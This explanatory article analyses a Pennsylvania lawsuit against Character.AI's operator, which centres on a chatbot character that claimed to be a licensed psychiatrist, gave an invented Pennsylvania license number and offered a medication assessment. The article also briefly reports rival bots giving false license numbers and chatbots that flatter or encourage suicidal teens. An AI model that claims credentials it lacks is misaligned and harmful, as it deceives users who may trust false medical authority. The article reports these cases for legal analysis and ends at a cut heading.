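# Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine v. Character Technologies: the court case over chatbots that claim to be doctors

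## What is this case, and who is suing whom?

*Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine v. Character Technologies* is a lawsuit about chatbots that present themselves as doctors. The State Board of Medicine, which licenses physicians in Pennsylvania, filed it on May 1, 2026 against Character Technologies, Inc., which then owned and ran Character.AI. Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people chat with fictional characters whose lines come from an AI model. A state investigator had chatted with one of these characters, a psychiatrist named "Emilie", whose replies included a false Pennsylvania license number. The Board considers this the unlawful practice of medicine by the company and wants a court to stop it. The company has said publicly that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a notice saying so.

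The Board filed the case in the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania. As of early December 2026, no ruling from that court had been reported on whether the company had broken the law. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2, it announced a buyer for the platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), but the sale still needed court approval.

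The Board's account of the facts is therefore still an allegation, not a court's finding. It carries some weight because William C. King, a state investigator, signed a statement that the facts are true to the best of his knowledge, and he faces penalties if he knew any of them were false.

### How Character.AI works

A user creates a character by giving it a name and writing a description. The description of "Emilie" read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The company's large language model then generates the character's replies by predicting which words are likely to come next. The model is a program built from a huge quantity of books, articles, code and social media posts. Other users can find the character by searching, open a chat and type whatever they like.

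The Pennsylvania Department of State opened the case with its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). In it, the state's lawyers give a similar explanation of the technology, drawing on explainers from IBM, CNET and Mashable. They write that users can create characters that "can be trained" to have a personality. That wording is imprecise, because a user supplies a description and the underlying model remains the company's.

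This way of working also explains the license number. According to White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026), Kindroid, a rival company, told a reporter that when a user asks a physician character for its license number, the model produces something that fits the role, much as it would make up a patient history. The model cannot look anything up in the medical board's registry. Kindroid was describing its own model, and it has an obvious interest in this account because its characters had also given out false numbers. But the explanation fits how language models work in general.

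The Department of State says the platform has over 20 million monthly active users worldwide and over 18 million characters. The user figure comes from a post on the company's own blog about a change to its data systems. The character figure comes from a page of statistics that Naveen Kumar compiled for the website Demand Sage in February 2026, and the state's lawyers do not explain how Kumar arrived at it. Neither figure is specific to Pennsylvania. The petition alleges that some characters pose as health professionals and that a search for "psychiatry" returned a large number of results, but it gives no count of characters that pose this way.

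The basic service is free, and the investigator used a free account. Character.AI+ costs $9.99 a month and gives subscribers priority access and shorter waits.

One issue in the dispute is who is responsible for what a character tells people. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* quotes a company spokesperson who referred to "user-created Characters". Lawyers at the firm Dechert also say that a user created the character "Emilie". The state's lawyers do not identify who made "Emilie". They direct their claim at the company, which they say practices medicine unlawfully by "allowing" a character to talk with the public while it poses as a licensed doctor.

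### Why the Board sued, and not the attorney general

The petitioner, Pennsylvania's term for the side that brings this type of case, is the "Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, Department of State, State Board of Medicine". "Commonwealth" is the state's formal name for itself, the Department of State is the agency that oversees professional licensing, and the Board is the body within it that deals with physicians. Al Schmidt, the Secretary of the Commonwealth, runs the department as a member of Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, and the department's own lawyers signed the petition. The respondent, or the side being sued, is Character Technologies, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Redwood City, California.

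Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, whom voters elect separately from the governor, is not a party to the case, mostly because of how state law divides the work. According to the Shapiro Administration's February 2026 announcement, *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI*, the Department of State handles licensing and unlicensed practice, while the attorney general investigates breaches of the state's consumer protection law. The two offices agreed to share information about complaints and refer cases to each other.

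The Board bases its licensing claim on the Medical Practice Act, which reserves the practice of medicine to licensed people. The Act also forbids anyone but a medical doctor to "hold forth" as authorized to practice, meaning to present oneself as entitled to practice, through a title such as "physician" or in some other way. Section 422.38 lets the courts forbid unlicensed practice "on petition of the board or the commissioner" (the official in charge of the state's licensing bureau). It doesn't mention the attorney general. Under the same section, the Board doesn't have to show that a particular person was harmed, which helps its case because the only conversation in evidence is an investigator's.

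Unlike Pennsylvania, Kentucky sued the company under consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). That suit, filed in January 2026, concerns harm to minors. Sunday's stated worries are closer to Kentucky's. In an April interview quoted by Route Fifty, he talked about children who form unhealthy attachments to chatbots that flatter them, and about chatbots that encourage suicidal teenagers. A medical licensing statute would be poorly suited to most of these problems. At a March roundtable with Shapiro, Sunday acknowledged that officials have separate "lanes of duty" but said the lanes often overlap, according to the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday*.

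### The court

The Commonwealth Court, which dates from 1968 and has nine judges, is one of Pennsylvania's two intermediate appellate courts. Appellate courts usually review cases that have already been tried elsewhere, but the Commonwealth Court can also act as the trial court when Pennsylvania sues or is sued (Spotlight PA, 2023). To bring the case there, the state's lawyers cited 42 Pa.C.S. § 761(a)(2), which gives the court original jurisdiction, the power to hear a case from the start, over civil actions by the state government.

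The Board had a choice of courts. *The Pennsylvania Judiciary*, a guide to the state's courts, notes that the government may also bring such actions in the Courts of Common Pleas, Pennsylvania's ordinary trial courts.

The court's double role helps to explain the petition's cumbersome title, "petition for review in the nature of a complaint in equity". No earlier decision is under review, although "petition for review" sounds like an appeal. The phrase "in the nature of a complaint in equity" signals a new lawsuit that seeks an order about conduct rather than money. The Board wants the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery".

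An order like that is an injunction. A court grants a permanent injunction after deciding that the conduct is unlawful. A preliminary injunction stops the conduct while the case is still under way. When the Shapiro Administration announced the suit, it said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, but that phrase does not appear in the petition.

### From the budget address to the filing

In the February 2026 budget address, three months before the suit, Shapiro told lawmakers that some chatbots pass themselves off as real doctors and that the state had already found some that claimed Pennsylvania medical licenses. The Altoona Mirror's *State targets AI misinformation* (2026) quotes the passage. Later that month the administration announced public guidance on using AI safely, cooperation with the attorney general, and a task force at the Department of State with a channel for complaints from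 the public. The third measure led to the lawsuit.

The task force's job is to judge whether "AI companion" products, chatbots that people talk to for company or role-play, are engaging in unlicensed practice under existing law, and to decide what to do about it. By May the administration had added the question of whether licensed professionals were misusing such products. All 12 members of the task force are department employees, as White reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (2026). The department did not answer when White asked for their names and how it had picked them.

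The public can report chatbots to the department through a web form, by phone or by email. On its page *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, the department invites reports from anyone who has had a bad experience with a chatbot "providing unlicensed health care" or who suspects that this is happening to someone else. It also states that no AI chatbot holds a license for any health care profession in Pennsylvania. In March the administration reported nearly a dozen complaints and about 10 cases under review, and by the week after the filing the department had counted only 18 complaints.

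It is unclear whether one of those complaints led investigators to Character.AI. A department spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint was "confidential". Shapiro told CNN that the administration had "challenged" the department to try the technology and see what risks it posed. Schmidt similarly said, in a statement published by the Shapiro Administration, that the governor had given a direction early in the year to hold chatbot developers accountable if they mislead the public about medical qualifications. These accounts are compatible, since a complaint could have pointed investigators who were already looking to a particular site. They do show that the suit came out of a campaign the governor had started, and that the department was not just waiting for an injured patient to come forward.

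The administration was also working with the law it had. The budget address contained four proposals for new legislation:

- age checks and parental consent for companion chatbots
- detection of children's mentions of self-harm or violence, with referral to the authorities
- regular reminders to users that no human is on the other side
- a ban on sexual or violent content involving children

None of the four would directly address false claims to hold a medical license. A state House bill, House Bill 1925, came closer by calling for a clear disclaimer on any medical advice that an AI system writes. It had a hearing in December 2025 but no committee vote by March. The state Senate passed the SAFECHAT Act, a bill on chatbots and minors, by 49 votes to 1 in March, but in June it was still waiting for a vote in a House committee. So the Board relied on a licensing law that, as Duane Morris' *No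 AI Law, No Problem* notes, has been in force for decades.

The court stamped the petition as received at 3:16 p.m. on Friday, May 1. The administration made the suit public on Tuesday, May 5.

### What "first of its kind" means

In its announcement, the Shapiro Administration called the suit the country's first enforcement action "of its kind announced by a Governor". The claim covers only actions announced by governors, so it would still be true if an attorney general, another state's medical board or a private citizen had brought a similar case earlier. The administration did not define "of its kind", but the phrase most naturally means an action against a chatbot company for practicing medicine without a license.

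In a note to clients, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that the governor's office had called this the first action of its kind in the United States, but omitted the qualification about governors. Fortune (2026) kept it. Bloomberg Government made a different and more modest claim, that Pennsylvania had never before sued a bot's owner over the bot's medical content.

Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies, as had several families over harm to their children. In one case, a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot had pushed her teenage son to kill himself. The company and Google agreed to settle that case in January 2026, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. The Pennsylvania petition has a single count, which concerns a character that claimed to be a doctor and a company that holds no medical license. It makes no claim like those the families brought.

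## What did the state's investigator find, and what does the petition ask for?

The Board's evidence is one conversation between a state investigator and "Emilie". The state's lawyers describe it in paragraphs 17 to 29 of the petition, about two pages, and base a single legal claim on it.

### The conversation

The investigator works for the Pennsylvania Department of State's Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation. According to the department, he used his government email address to open a free account on the Character.AI website while in Harrisburg, the state capital. His location matters because the Board accuses the company of practicing medicine in Pennsylvania.

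He next created his own character "to interact with other characters". The lawyers do not explain this step, but they probably mean a persona, a profile of the user that influences the model's replies. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, mention that the site personalizes messages this way. The petition does not describe the investigator's persona, so it is unclear whether it steered the conversation.

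The investigator searched for "psychiatry", found many characters and chose "Emilie". Her description presented her as a doctor of psychiatry and the user as her patient before he had typed anything. He told her that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character brought up depression and offered to book him in for an assessment. He asked whether she could do the assessment herself, to see if medication might help. She answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

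The character also claimed that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years, and was fully registered as a psychiatry specialist with the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. The investigator then asked about Pennsylvania, his home state. "I actually am licensed in PA", the character replied, and mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia". It gave its Pennsylvania license number as PS306189.

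The lawyers' account ends there, with no diagnosis, completed assessment or recommendation of a drug. Governor Shapiro described the exchange in stronger terms on CNN. He said that the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice" within minutes and that the information was "really dangerous", according to the interview reproduced in the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Nothing in the petition shows that the information was dangerous, and the closest thing to advice in it is the mention of depression. Shapiro also spoke of danger to children, which the petition does not mention. The full conversation may contain more than the lawyers described, but their legal claim rests mainly on what the character said about its credentials.

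### The license number

PS306189 does not look like a physician's license number. A Pennsylvania medical doctor's number starts with "MD", followed by five or six digits and sometimes a final letter, according to Elite Learning's *Pennsylvania Physician First Renewal Ebook*, a continuing education course for doctors.

The prefix "PS" belongs to psychologists. They are not physicians, and a different body, the State Board of Psychology, licenses them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's lists of disciplined professionals show the pattern. In *Disciplinary Actions June 2025* (2025), the only Board of Medicine entry has an MD number and the only Board of Psychology entry has a PS number. In *Disciplinary Actions April 2025* (2025), eight of the nine Board of Medicine entries have MD numbers, and the one psychologist has a PS number.

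The character claimed to be a psychiatrist but gave a license number in the format for psychologists, as one would expect if the model made it up.

The state's lawyers allege only that PS306189 is not a valid number for practicing "medicine and surgery", which would be true of any psychologist's number. They do not address whether the Board of Psychology ever issued this one. The board probably did not, since the two psychologists' numbers in the lists, 009293 and 016815, are far lower, but two examples are too few to be sure.

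The wrong prefix is unlikely to help the company much. The character had just claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, in a conversation about whether it could assess a patient for medication, and few patients would know what the letters mean. A made-up number could also belong to a real person. A headline from the television station WNEP, listed by the Shapiro Administration, reported that the bot had given the station's staff an actual doctor's license number. A user who looked up such a number would find a genuine license and might trust the bot more.

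### What 45,500 interactions means

According to the petition, "Emilie" had had about 45,500 "user interactions" by April 17, 2026. The petition does not define the term. Character.AI shows an interaction count on each character's page, which *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) describes as the total number of message exchanges across all users. The lawyers probably took their figure from that page, in which case it counts messages rather than people. For example, 910 users who each exchanged 50 messages with "Emilie" would produce that total.

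Two research teams have collected interaction counts for millions of characters, which gives an idea of how popular "Emilie" was.

| Characters | Median interactions per character |
|---|---|
| About 3 million, collected July 2024 to January 2025 (Lee and Joseph) | 373 |
| 5.76 million, collected April to August 2025 (Kieserman and colleagues) | 733 |
| The 784,137 of these that came from the site's own curated list | about 20,200 |
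| The 1,468 most popular of the 5.76 million | about 28.8 million |

"Emilie" was used far more than a typical character, with about 62 times the median count in the larger collection. The site's most popular characters had a median count more than 600 times Emilie's. These comparisons are rough because counts build up over time, and the researchers gathered their data up to 21 months before the state took its figure.

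The figure does help the Board as evidence that "Emilie" was open to the public and in real use. It also makes it very unlikely that the investigator set up the character himself to get the answers he wanted.

The interaction count does not show how many users were in Pennsylvania, how many asked about credentials or how many believed the answers. Some summaries of the case are unclear about this. The law firm Cooley (2026) wrote that the character had about 45,500 interactions "during which" it claimed medical credentials and gave a fabricated license number. This could suggest that the character made these claims thousands of times, but the petition describes them in only one conversation.

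### How strong the evidence is

The state's lawyers do not name the investigator who talked to "Emilie". He was probably William King, who verified the petition and has the same job title. King's signed, unsworn statement is enough to start a lawsuit, but at a hearing the Board would probably need a record of the conversation or testimony from whoever held it.

The published petition has no transcript or screenshots attached. It quotes three of the character's replies, and the rest is the lawyers' paraphrase. It doesn't include the investigator's exact questions or any replies that might have undercut the character's claims, such as a reminder that it was an AI. The state could presumably supply the full conversation easily, since the investigator had it in front of him.

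The character claimed a Pennsylvania license only after the investigator asked about one, so the company could argue that he drew the claim out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An AI chatbot said it was licensed to practice psychiatry in Pennsylvania* (2026) describes him as "roleplaying" a person with those symptoms, and the company says its site is for role-play. Shapiro answered in the CNN interview that investigators used official email addresses and were not hiding who they were. That shows openness toward the company, which could see the address, but it has little bearing on whether the investigator was playing a part in the chat.

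Still, the objection that the investigator prompted the answer seems fairly weak. A cautious patient would ask a doctor the same question, and that is when a false answer does the most damage. The investigator also didn't write the description "Doctor of psychiatry", which was already there when he found the character.

More seriously, the petition does not mention the warnings on the screen. The company told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its disclaimers are "prominent", and White also found prominent labels on Character.AI. The investigator must have seen whatever labels the site was showing that day, but a judge who read only the petition would not know what an ordinary user saw.

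Nor do the lawyers allege that "Emilie" injured anyone, though the statute does not require them to.

It is also hard to tell from the petition how common the problem is on Character.AI. The petition describes only one character, "Emilie". The Shapiro Administration said in its press release that investigators had found several characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, but only "one instance" of a false claim to a Pennsylvania license.

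Reporting on rival products makes the conversation easy to believe. In June, White ran a similar test on other companion and role-play chatbots, and characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie, gave the number "12345". A character on Replika at first declined to give medical advice, and gave a license number only after White told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

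These tests show that an investigator would not have needed any unusual trick to get such answers, though they are not direct evidence about "Emilie". The conversation very probably went much as the lawyers describe it. It is harder to say whether it amounts to practicing medicine and, if so, who was practicing.

### One count and one request

The petition contains one legal claim, that the company violated the Medical Practice Act by practicing medicine without a license. The lawyers point in particular to the use of the title "Psychiatrist" and the false license number. They attribute both to the company because the character runs on its AI system.

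The first point does not quite match the evidence, because the word "psychiatrist" appears in neither the character's description nor the replies that the lawyers quote. The description uses "Doctor of psychiatry", and the character called itself "a Doctor". The difference is probably minor, because the Act's list of forbidden titles is open-ended and includes "physician" and "doctor of medicine".

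In the petition, the Board asks the court only to order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". It does not request damages, a fine or the costs of the investigation. The notice on the petition's front pages warns the company that it could lose money or property, but that is general wording about what can happen to someone who ignores a lawsuit. Other penalties remain possible under the Act, which makes an injunction available in addition to any other civil or criminal proceedings.

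The lawyers also quote the part of the Act under which a court that finds unlawful practice "shall enjoin" the offender until he has a license. This describes a permanent injunction. The petition does not request the preliminary injunction that the Shapiro Administration announced in its press release, which would normally require a separate application to the court.

Descriptions of the case often make the request sound broader than it is. Health Law Advisor, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reported that the Board wants to stop the company from providing chatbots that "include characters that purport to be health care professionals". Those words come from paragraph 12 of the petition, which alleges what is on the site, and not from the order that the Board requested. The blog post quotes the requested order correctly in its next sentence. Dechert wrote that the state is seeking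 a preliminary injunction "to prohibit chatbots from acting as medical" professionals, wording that is closer to the press release than to the petition.

The order the Board requested covers only the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery. A ban on characters that claim to be health care professionals would also cover those posing as nurses, dentists and psychologists, whom other Pennsylvania boards license. It might even cover a fictional surgeon in a user's hospital drama.

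That wording is narrower but vague. It does not specify whether the company would have to delete "Emilie", block every character from claiming a license, or put a stronger warning on doctor characters. It also does not mention Pennsylvania, although the count is limited to conduct in the state. The required changes would depend on what the court decides the "practice of medicine" includes.

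## Can a company practice medicine through a chatbot under Pennsylvania law?

A company can probably practice medicine through a chatbot, because Pennsylvania law generally counts a corporation as a "person" and the Medical Practice Act forbids any unlicensed person to claim to be a doctor. Whether Character Technologies did so is harder to say, and depends mostly on whether the court treats the words of the chatbot "Emilie" as the company's own. The legislature passed the Act in 1985, and the most relevant Pennsylvania decisions on unlicensed practice involve a healer, a midwife and a department store rather than software.

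### What the Act counts as medicine

Section 422.2 of the Act defines "medicine and surgery" as the art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". It includes the healing art "with or without drugs". The only exception is healing by prayer or other spiritual means, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. The Act describes the healing arts as the science and skill of "diagnosis and treatment in any manner whatsoever" of any disease or ailment.

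Pennsylvania courts took a similarly broad view long before 1985. In *Commonwealth v. Seibert* (1918), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Philadelphia healer whose office sign read "Dr. J. A. Seibert, Neuropath". Seibert charged a fee for each treatment, in which he manipulated the area around a patient's affected body part on the theory that this regulated its blood supply. He used no drugs and argued that neuropathy was not medicine. Justice Stewart wrote for the court that the 1911 licensing law covered the whole art of healing, whatever means the healer used.

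On this reading, a chat could amount to practicing medicine even though a chatbot cannot examine anyone. The definition still needs a limit. If mentioning depression to people who feel sad and tired were enough, a self-help writer would be practicing medicine.

The Commonwealth Court, which is hearing the Character.AI case, set one limit in *Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (2008). Diane Goslin was a lay midwife without a nursing license who worked with Amish and other families. She checked pregnant women, delivered babies, examined newborns and did some Pap tests. The Board fined her $10,000 for practicing medicine without a license and $1,000 for practicing midwifery without one.

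The court reversed both fines. Judge Friedman reasoned that licensed nurse-midwives may lawfully do this work without being doctors, so midwifery could not be the same as "medicine and surgery". Four of the seven judges supported that reasoning. Two dissented from it, including Judge Smith-Ribner, who argued that Goslin had to diagnose to tell a normal pregnancy from a complicated one. The court threw out the smaller fine because the Board had relied on a 1929 midwifery law it had not mentioned in its charges.

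*Goslin* makes it harder for the Board to prove that "Emilie" practiced medicine. Psychologists, who are not physicians, also assess people for depression, so by Friedman's logic an offer to do so is not necessarily an offer to practice medicine. But psychologists in Pennsylvania cannot prescribe medication. The most useful part of the exchange for the Board is therefore when the investigator asked whether the character could do an assessment to see if medication might help, and it answered that this was within its remit as a doctor.

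### The four forbidden acts

Section 422.10 forbids four things to anyone who is not a medical doctor. They appear in FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery*:

- practicing medicine and surgery
- purporting to practice it
- holding forth as authorized to practice it, through the use of a title
- holding forth as authorized to practice it in any other way

The evidence that anyone practiced medicine is thin. The character offered an assessment but, as far as the petition shows, never carried one out. The law firm Troutman wrote in *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) that the character said it was authorized to prescribe medication, but the reply quoted in the petition makes a weaker claim. Lawyers at the Pennsylvania Department of State allege in general terms that the company practiced medicine, but their two specific points,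 about the title and the license number, both concern holding forth.

To purport to practice means to claim to be practicing, whether or not the claim is true. "Emilie" fits this description fairly well, since it claimed seven years of practice and spoke of the assessment as part of its job. The Board quotes this part of § 422.10 but does not develop a separate argument from it.

Holding forth is easier to prove, because the Board needs only the character's words. It doesn't have to show that anyone received care, paid a fee or believed the claim, and the judges don't have to decide where health information ends and medicine begins. "Doctor of psychiatry" and "a Doctor" both look like the kind of title that § 422.10 forbids. The license claim fits even better under the ban on holding forth in any other way, because "I actually am licensed in PA", followed by a number, is a direct claim to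 be authorized to practice in Pennsylvania.

In *Goslin*, the Board itself concluded that Goslin had not presented herself as a doctor, though she had cared for patients for years. In this case, "Emilie" claimed to be a doctor but, as far as the petition shows, provided no care.

Pennsylvania law has long distinguished practicing medicine from holding oneself out as a practitioner. In *Commonwealth v. Read* (1921), Judge Orlady described an indictment that accused the defendant of both. Judge Linn, in the same period, wrote about a chiropractor convicted on separate counts of practicing medicine, holding himself out as a practitioner and diagnosing disease.

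Even so, a person can say "I'm a doctor" without breaking the law, as an actor in a hospital drama does. In *Seibert*, Stewart wrote that the 1911 law was meant to reserve "the right to invite public confidence" in one's medical skill to people with a license. Seibert used a sign to invite sick people in for treatment. The Board can argue that "Emilie" did something similar by offering to book an appointment. The company can answer that a character on a role-play site, with a notice that it is fictional, does not invite such confidence.

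### The wording of the injunction power

The court's power to issue an injunction comes from *63 Pa. Stat. § 422.38* (1985), which makes it unlawful to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a license and lets the courts forbid "unlawful practice". This section is narrower than § 422.10 because it does not mention holding forth. The company could therefore argue that a false claim to a license, with no treatment, breaks § 422.10 but gives the court no ground for an injunction under § 422.38.

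The state's lawyers avoid this difficulty by treating § 422.10 as the Act's definition of unauthorized practice. The section is headed "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery" and includes holding forth, which supports their reading. So does *Seibert*, where Stewart wrote that the defendant had practiced medicine, "that is, he held himself out to the public" as skilled in healing. The company could reply that Seibert had also treated patients, and that Stewart was interpreting an older law.

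The offer of an assessment gives the Board another way around the problem, because an unlicensed person who offers to practice medicine breaks § 422.38 directly. In a footnote in *Goslin*, Friedman noted that the Act did not let the Board fine someone for holding herself out as a nurse-midwife, but that § 422.38 did make it unlawful to attempt to offer to practice as one. The court did not need that footnote to decide the case, so it does not bind later judges, but it suggests that the Board would be wise to rely on both the license claim and the offer of an assessment. The Act's provision on fines applies to a person who "practices", which may also help explain why the Board went to court for an order instead of imposing a fine itself, as it did with Goslin.

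If the court finds that the company engaged in unlawful practice, § 422.38 requires an injunction that lasts until the offender obtains a license. An injunction against Character Technologies would have no obvious end, because § 422.2 defines a medical doctor as an "individual" with one of the Board's licenses, and a company can't become one.

### Is a company a "person"?

The company might argue that this mismatch shows the legislature was thinking only of human beings. Section 422.38 also refers to the offender as "him". The argument is weak because 1 Pa.C.S. § 1991, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "person" in Pennsylvania statutes to include a corporation unless the context clearly indicates otherwise, while "individual" means a natural person.

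The Medical Practice Act forbids a "person" to practice without a license but allows only an "individual" to become a medical doctor. If the legislature had wanted to leave corporations out of the ban, it could have written "individual" there too.

The list in § 1991 doesn't include computer programs, so "Emilie" is very unlikely to count as a person who could break the Act. The Board therefore has to attribute the chatbot's words to the company or to a human being.

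In *Neill v. Gimbel Bros., Inc.* (1938), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court barred a corporation from practicing a licensed profession through others. A group of optometrists had sued a Philadelphia department store that rented space to a partnership running an optical department. The partnership employed licensed optometrists to test customers' eyes. The lease required all advertising to use the name "Gimbels". Customers received bills in the store's name, and the store received the fees and could dismiss the staff.

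The trial judge ordered the store not to practice optometry or hold itself out as an optometrist, but he saw nothing unlawful in hiring licensed people to do the work. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Schaffer, extended the order to cover practicing "directly or indirectly" and barred the store from employing optometrists to examine its customers' eyes. Schaffer relied on a Massachusetts decision under which a corporation that employs a licensed professional to serve the public is itself practicing without a license. He also worried that professionals would care less about ethics if they worked for an employer who mainly wanted to sell glasses.

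Although *Gimbel* concerned the state's optometry law, and the people who tested customers' eyes were qualified, it refutes the simplest objection, that a company cannot practice a profession because it has no hands or eyes. Schaffer looked at who controlled the work, whose name was on it and who took the money.

### Whose words were they?

The investigator read a character description, apparently written by a user, and replies generated by the company's model. The state's lawyers do not separate the two, but who wrote the text affects each part of their claim.

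| Words or conduct | Probable source | Forbidden act it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." | The user who set up the character | Holding forth by title |
| "It's within my remit as a Doctor" | The company's model | Holding forth by title |
| Claim to seven years of practice | The company's model | Purporting to practice |
| Claim to a Pennsylvania license, with a number | The company's model | Holding forth in another way |
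| Offer of an assessment | The company's model | Attempting to offer to practice (§ 422.38) |

The license number is the state's best evidence on this point. The description is seven words long and contains nothing about Pennsylvania, London or a license. The company's model made up those details in response to the investigator's questions, and the company's website showed them to him. The user who set up "Emilie" did not write them and may never have seen them. If the false number was anyone's claim, it was more plausibly the company's than the user's. Section 422.10 also does not require that the person knew a claim was false, so the company could not escape liability simply by saying it had never heard of "Emilie".

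The best counterargument is that Character Technologies itself never claimed to be a doctor. The investigator was reading about the career of a character called "Emilie", and nobody would conclude from the chat that the company had a medical degree. To hold forth as authorized usually means to present oneself as authorized. Al Schmidt, the head of the Department of State, described the rule that way when he announced the suit, saying in a news release quoted by Duane Morris that "you cannot hold yourself out as a licensed medical professional" without credentials.

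The petition's wording strengthens this reply. In paragraph 16, the state's lawyers accuse the company of "allowing" a character to talk with the public "while the character holds itself out" as a doctor. Read literally, this means that the character held forth as a doctor and the company let it. But § 422.10 does not ban allowing someone else to hold forth. Lawyers at McDermott similarly suggest in *Character flaw* that the company may not have written the false claims itself and may only have made them possible through the site's design.

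The state's argument is stronger in paragraph 33, where it alleges that the company practiced medicine "through the use of its artificial intelligence system". On that account, the model is a tool the company uses. This fits the text of the Act better and matches how the replies were produced.

A change in the law's wording may also help the state a little. The 1911 law under which Seibert was convicted barred a person from holding "himself or herself forth" as a practitioner. In the 1985 Act, the phrase is just "hold forth as authorized". The Board could argue that a company violates the Act by presenting a character as authorized to practice, even if the company makes no claim about itself. But there is no sign that the legislature intended such a change, and the phrase still most naturally describes a claim about oneself.

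Some of the factors that Schaffer considered in *Gimbel* favor the Board here, and others favor Character Technologies. The company had a great deal of control because it ran the model and could remove a character or change what the model would say. The evidence on payment is weaker for the Board. The store in *Gimbel* collected a fee for each eye examination, whereas the investigator paid nothing and the $9.99 subscription buys faster access to the whole site. The store also advertised eye care under its own name. The Board does not allege that Character Technologies advertised psychiatric care, although the company's search page led the investigator to "Emilie" when he typed "psychiatry".

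A judge may also hesitate to accept the state's argument because, if every reply from the model is the company's own statement, the company is responsible under the Act for whatever any of its millions of characters claims to be. The court could avoid that result by holding the company responsible only if it knew about such claims and failed to act. That rule would be sensible, but the judges would have to add it to the Act themselves. They could instead rely on the idea of inviting public confidence, which would exclude characters that no reasonable user would consult.

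The state has the stronger argument about the license number, because no other person wrote it. Its argument about the title in the description is weaker, because a user probably supplied those words. Section 230, a federal law, raises a similar question about who provided the content.

Law firms that advise technology companies tend to take the theory seriously, though their predictions are meant to make clients careful. Troutman expects that other states with broadly worded bans on unlicensed practice could copy the theory, and says the outcome in Pennsylvania will probably influence whether they do. McDermott calls such statutes a possible "pathway for enforcement".

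### Laws written for chatbots

California dealt with the attribution problem through Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026. It extends the state's existing bans on misleading health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them, whether in the system's advertising or in its operation. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Under a law like this, the Board would need to show only that the company deployed the system and that the system claimed to be a licensed doctor, not that "Emilie" spoke for Character Technologies.

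The company could argue that California's legislators would not have passed the California law if ordinary licensing laws already covered chatbots. This argument isn't very persuasive, because legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt, and a California bill from 2025 is poor evidence of what Pennsylvania's legislators meant in 1985.

Other states are also legislating on chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills introduced in 2026. Rhode Island enacted two laws in June, one on AI in mental health treatment, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). In May, the New York Senate passed a bill that would stop chatbot operators from disclaiming liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Dechert reported that the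 attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day under the bill, which was then awaiting action in the Assembly.

Pennsylvania does not appear to have enacted a comparable law since the Board sued in May. Shapiro signed two laws on AI in October, but neither would apply to "Emilie":

- Senate Bill 806 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated content that could mislead consumers about what they are buying. It takes effect 60 days after Shapiro signed it on October 22, as WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026) explains. A character's reply in a chat is not an advertisement in any ordinary sense.
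- House Bill 2474 strengthens the rules on reporting AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026).

Two other bills passed the state House in the autumn and went to the Senate. The first, on companion chatbots and minors, passed 133 to 70 on September 28. It would require safeguards and disclosures, and violations could cost a company up to $100,000 a day. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that the attorney general would enforce it, so it would not give the Board new power.

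The second bill passed by 144 votes to 59 at about the same time. It would require health care facilities to tell patients when they use AI to make clinical decisions, and require a human to review any decision to end a patient's benefits. The Chestnut Hill Local's *PA moves on AI use in healthcare* describes a bill aimed at hospitals and insurers, which would probably not cover role-play sites.

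Neither bill had much time left. By late October, each chamber had only two session days scheduled after the November election, and KYW Newsradio's *Here’s what Pa. bills have and haven’t been signed into law* (2026) said legislators were unlikely to get much done on those days. Any bill that had not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year session on November 30 would lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in 2027. When Shapiro signed the advertising law, he said that "we need to get real guardrails passed into law", WPXI reported. For now, the Board has to rely on the 1985 Act.

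### The suits against OpenAI

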